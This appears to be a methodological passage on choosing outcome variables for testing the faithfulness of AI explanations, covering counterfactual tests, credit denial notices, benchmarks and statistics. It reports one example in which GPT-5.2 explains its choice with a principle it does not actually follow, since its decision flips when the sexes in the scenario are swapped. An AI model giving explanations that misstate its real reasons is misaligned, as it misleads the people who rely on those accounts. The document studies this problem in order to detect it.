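Testing against changed answers gives a simple reward for training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. An explanation earned 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. A reward based on the original Counterfactual Test would have taught the models to repeat the question.

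Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on inserted random words and on inserted biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". With random words, the phi-CCT rose from low starting points to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For biased hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models learned to predict whether a hint would flip their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

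Cheah and colleagues balanced these datasets so that half of the insertions flipped the answer, to stop the models from earning rewards by not mentioning the inserted words. This makes the scores hard to compare with those from ordinary random insertions. A model that mentions 76.8% of the words that flip the answer and 23.2% of the others has a phi-CCT of 0.536 on balanced data, but only 0.27 if 5% of the insertions flip the answer.

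The models' explanations became shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence, but the models did not learn to copy more of the question. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, but it may leave out context that a reader needs. Training on one kind of insertion carried over to new datasets but rarely to the other kind. The exception was Llama, which reached 0.178 on biased hints after training on random words.

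Cheah and colleagues also based the reward on which insertions had flipped the original model's answer, and they kept using those labels while training changed the model. They acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from the model's decisions drifting towards the labels. Borderline decisions seem most likely to drift, but the labels don't show which decisions were borderline.

### Predicting the model's other answers

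An explanation can mention the right word and still be useless, for instance if it gets the direction of the word's influence wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a similar input, rather than searching the explanation for words. The paper also criticises random insertions for producing incoherent text and for changing only one thing at a time.

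A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It guesses how the first model will answer the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

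Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew the 7,000 pairs of questions from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in at most two features. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. The models' own explanations therefore contained some information that the other models' explanations lacked.

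In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A word search would not have caught this, because the explanation fails by stating a rule that the model doesn't follow.

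The trend with model size was also less clear than in Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher gains, but the commercial models showed no pattern. The two studies differ in their models, questions and scoring, so the choice of outcome variable is only one possible reason for the difference.

This test also relies on the top answer, so an explanation gets no credit for correctly describing a change that makes "heart disease" much less likely but leaves it the top answer. Random variation in the model's answers also limits the score. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from Qwen3-32B and calculated that a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Asking predictors to estimate the probability of each answer would remove this limit, but the tester would need the model's probabilities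 or many samples for every question.

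## How should the outcome variable be chosen for a given claim?

An explanation can be right about one output of a model and wrong about another, so the outcome variable should depend on what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues give a general version of this argument for two kinds of explanation, attributions and selected sets of important features. They break a faithfulness criterion into three choices:

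- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester sets against the original
- the assessment rule, meaning what counts as a good result in each comparison
- the aggregation rule, which combines the assessments, usually by averaging them

All three use a score, a single number such as the probability or logit of the class the model originally predicted. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form. For example, a larger drop in the score counts as better under both comprehensiveness and AOPC, and both average the drop in the same way. They differ only in which features the tester removes.

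Disagreement can remain even when everyone agrees on the score. In one example, an invented four-feature model gives the original input a score of 20, and three attributions each rank a different pair of features highest.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
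| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion prefers a different explanation, although the model, input and score are the same throughout.

### What faithfulness leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues think that criteria for faithfulness disagree mostly because people share a concept but fill in its details differently, rather than because they have rival concepts or measure the same thing with different errors. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can check an explanation's accuracy until it makes a definite claim. If an explanation marks "savage" and "brilliant" as important, it may mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so neither is a faulty measurement of the other. A tester therefore has to justify the choice of outcome variable by the explanation's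 form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues fix the score before comparing criteria and do not ask which score to use, but their reasoning also applies to that choice. A heat map does not show whether "savage" matters to the logit, the probability or the label. If a logit drop and a probability drop rank two explanations differently, the two measures test different claims, and more data will not make them agree. By contrast, a probability read from the model and one estimated from a hundred sampled replies differ only by measurement error, which more samples will reduce.

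The framework does not cover every outcome variable. With two classes, the assessment rule can be used to detect a flipped prediction by checking whether the score crosses the threshold. But KL divergence does not reduce to the score of one class.

### Credit denial notices

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to give reasons for denying credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons when a model makes the decision. The model predicts the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender denies the application if that probability exceeds a threshold. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages the change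 in the log-odds of default that each factor causes. These averages are a form of Shapley value called B-Shap, and the denial notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

Shanklin and colleagues firmly conclude that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approved it, and one of the official examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's illustration instead uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

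They find it harder to settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (use of available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap assigns 2 to each of the interacting features, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would remove the whole 4. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

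Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work. They adopt log-odds from the bank's procedure and do not compare them with probabilities or decisions. The comparison below adds the assumptions that the reference profile has log-odds of −8, which puts the applicant's log-odds at 1.5 (an 82% probability of default), and that the lender denies anyone whose probability of default is above 10%. The decision column scores a denial as 1 and an approval as 0.

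| Factor | B-Shap, log-odds | B-Shap, probability | B-Shap, decision | Default probability after correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 0.200 | 0.08 | 18% |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 0.170 | 0.08 | 27% |
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 0.224 | 0.42 | 8% |
| High utilisation | 2.0 | 0.224 | 0.42 | 8% |

The notice based on log-odds lists delinquency and inquiries. A notice based on the probability or the decision lists credit history and utilisation, the only two factors either of which would lead to approval if corrected alone. The order changes because the probability stays below 8% unless credit history, utilisation and at least one other factor are all bad. Without this interaction, each factor would add a fixed amount to the log-odds, and a factor that ranked higher on log-odds could never rank lower on the probability or the decision, though it could tie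 on the decision.

Using the decision as the output can leave this notice with nothing to report, although it seems the natural choice because the applicant wants to know why the lender said no. With a threshold of 5%, no single correction would reverse this denial. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, so correcting only one changes nothing when both are bad. A lender would then need a graded measure, such as how far each correction moves the applicant towards the threshold.

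Log-odds suit a claim about how the model scored the applicant. They also suit another purpose of the notices, discouraging discrimination, because an auditor would want to know if a protected characteristic raised someone's score even without changing the decision. A test that counted only changed decisions would miss this. Probability suits a lender that sets interest rates or credit limits by expected loss, which is proportional to the probability of default. Sarpong and Commey use the probability of default in their credit example, so published examples differ. The regulation does not determine whether to use log-odds or probability, because it does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

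### Can tests with known answers settle the choice?

Some researchers prefer to test fidelity metrics on models whose workings they already know. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree checks one pixel after another, so they treat the pixels on its path as a perfect explanation. All four metrics they tested gave these explanations imperfect scores. The best was 30% away from the expected value, and they conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

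That conclusion depends on what the perfect explanation describes. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, but the metrics measure what happens when pixels change. Changing a pixel on the path has no effect if both branches after its check lead to the same prediction. The study also weighted each pixel by how well it had separated the training data, and these weights need not match how much changing the pixel affects the output. Some of the 30% may therefore come from comparing two different claims rather than from errors in the metrics.

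Other benchmarks define the true explanation in terms of a particular outcome variable. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the true importance of a part as the model's output with the part minus its output without it. Their images show birds with removable beaks and wings, and the image model they build on was trained on birds with missing parts so that altered images would resemble its training data. The output can be either class scores or probabilities, and switching between them changes the true importances. In their version for tabular data, the tester lowers one feature by a hundredth of its range. This rarely changes the predicted class, so nearly every true importance would be zero if the output were the decision. Such a benchmark can show how well a method recovers effects on a chosen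 output, but not which output to choose.

Once the claim is fixed, it is very useful to test metrics on cases where the right answer is known. Planted triggers can show whether a metric detects a cause that researchers know is there, and diagnosticity can show how often it scores the better of two explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava argue that designers of metrics should put diagnosticity first. In their tests, no metric beat chance in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable, paraphrasing, did so significantly in five.

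*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) supports benchmarks with known answers but acknowledges that they can only partly validate a method, since artificial data cannot cover every realistic condition. The answers can also be mislabelled. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* found that a benchmark's documentation contradicted its released data about what the labels meant, so anyone who trusted the documentation would have mistaken the model's correct answers for incorrect ones and vice versa.

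### Matching outcomes to claims

The table below lists common claims, the outcome variable that tests each one most directly, and a second measurement that catches a likely error.

| Claim | Main outcome variable | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer because of these words | Argmax flip | Fall in the lead over the runner-up |
| This word contributes this much to the score | The score that the explanation divides up | Probability drop, if people will act on the probability |
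| This circuit explains the choice between two answers | Logit difference | Combined probability of the two answers |
| This circuit reproduces the model's whole output | KL divergence or total variation distance | Agreement on the top answer |
| Removing this feature makes the model flatter users less | Grades of full responses | Fluency and accuracy on other tasks |

In the film review, deleting "brilliant" changed the label and deleting "savage" did not. This result is evidence against the claim that the model chose "positive" because of "savage", but not against the claim that "savage" raised the logit for "positive". A researcher who is still searching for components needs a continuous measure, even if the final claim is about a decision.

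A tester who cannot measure the right output can narrow the claim to what they can measure. For example, someone who sees only a chatbot's replies cannot test whether a sentence in the prompt lowers the logit of one token, but can test whether removing the sentence changes the reply.

### When the model hides its probabilities

Access to token log-probabilities is becoming less dependable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that earlier flagship models returned them readily, but newer closed models often return them only for certain variants or settings, and the newest releases in several model families do not return them. Access also depends on the interface. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that log-probabilities for Gemini were unavailable through Google's own Gemini interface but available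 through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service.

Even when an interface returns probabilities, they may be incomplete. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) notes that a list of the most likely tokens can leave out some ways of writing the answer, such as a version with a leading space, and that some interfaces rescale the listed probabilities to sum to one. In such cases, the paper counts how often each answer appears in repeated replies and puts a confidence bound on the frequency.

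Repeated sampling works better for comparisons across many inputs than for a single prediction. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated next-token probabilities for millions of text prefixes from samples alone. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.71 with one sample per prefix, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. One sample gives almost no information about any one prefix, since the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

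Another option is to study an open model in place of the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They removed one part of the input at a time and used log-odds as the outcome variable. Pairs of models agreed much more on predictions than on which parts of the input mattered. The gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and reversed when both models were right. So if an open model gives the same answers as a closed one, that is not enough evidence that it gives them for the same reasons.

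Testing full responses takes far more compute and grading than testing single tokens. Sampling ten 1,000-token replies to each of 500 prompts, before and after an intervention, produces 10 million tokens and 10,000 replies to grade. Measuring next-token probabilities on the same prompts takes 1,000 forward passes and produces no text to grade.

### How many inputs does a comparison need?

Suppose that ablating the words chosen by one explanation flips the answer on 4% of 500 inputs, and that a second explanation, tested on 500 different inputs, has a flip rate of 6%. If all the inputs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

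√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) = 0.0138

The difference of 0.02 is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 1,900 inputs for each explanation.

Testing both explanations on the same 500 inputs usually helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired design for comparing two language models, and the same formula works for two explanations. If *b* inputs flip only under the first explanation and *c* only under the second, then with *n* inputs the standard error is

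√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The flip rates are still 4% and 6% (20 and 30 flips), but the precision now depends on how many flips occur on the same inputs.

| Flips under both | Only under the first | Only under the second | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0.0141 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.0109 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.0063 | 3.2 |

Pairing therefore gives strong evidence if the second explanation flips every input the first does and ten more, but no advantage if the two flip entirely different inputs. The two flip rates alone do not show which of these happened.

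Sampling answers adds another source of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions, and finds that the first usually contributes more noise to paired comparisons. For a test of 164 programming questions, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models falls from 11 percentage points without pairing to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when the tester also averages repeated answers.

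Using the model's answer probabilities directly removes the noise that comes from sampling answers. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, Miller calculates that using it cuts the variance by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer. Averaging four sampled answers cuts it by half. Miller advises against reducing the noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its top answer. In a faithfulness test, that would also change the outcome variable from the drop in probability to whether the top answer changes.

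Related inputs make a result look more certain than it is. If the 500 inputs were five paraphrases each of 100 reviews, and all versions of a review behaved alike, the test would have only 100 independent inputs and the standard error would be more than twice as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

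The same paper runs a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. Flip rates from sampled answers need this check. If a two-class model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, two sampled answers will differ 18% of the time even when the intervention does nothing, far more than the 4% and 6% in the example.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Researchers would report the output, the features and how the study displays them, the baseline, and the attribution method's treatment of missing features, path or sampling scheme, and mathematical properties. They would also report random seeds and uncertainty, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known weaknesses that apply, and check that the heat map changes when they randomise the model or its training labels. Sarpong and Commey present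 the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

The checklist asks which output the attribution explains but does not separately ask which output the faithfulness test measures. One of their examples shows why both matter. It explains the logit of an image classifier and reports an insertion score of 0.74, without stating whether the insertion curve plots a logit or a probability. Adapted to faithfulness tests, the checklist would ask a study to state:

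- the claim under test and the output it concerns
- the exact outcome variable, including the rival answer for a logit difference, the direction of a KL divergence, and the temperature and number of samples for generated text
- what the tester removed, and what replaced it
- how the study scores and averages the results, including ties and inputs that never flip
- the number of independent inputs, the paired difference with its standard error, and the result of a null test
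- whether the researchers chose the outcome variable before seeing the results, and what a second one showed

For the middle row of the pairing table, the study would report 20 and 30 flips on the same 500 inputs, with 10 flips in common, and a difference of 2.0 percentage points (standard error 1.1).
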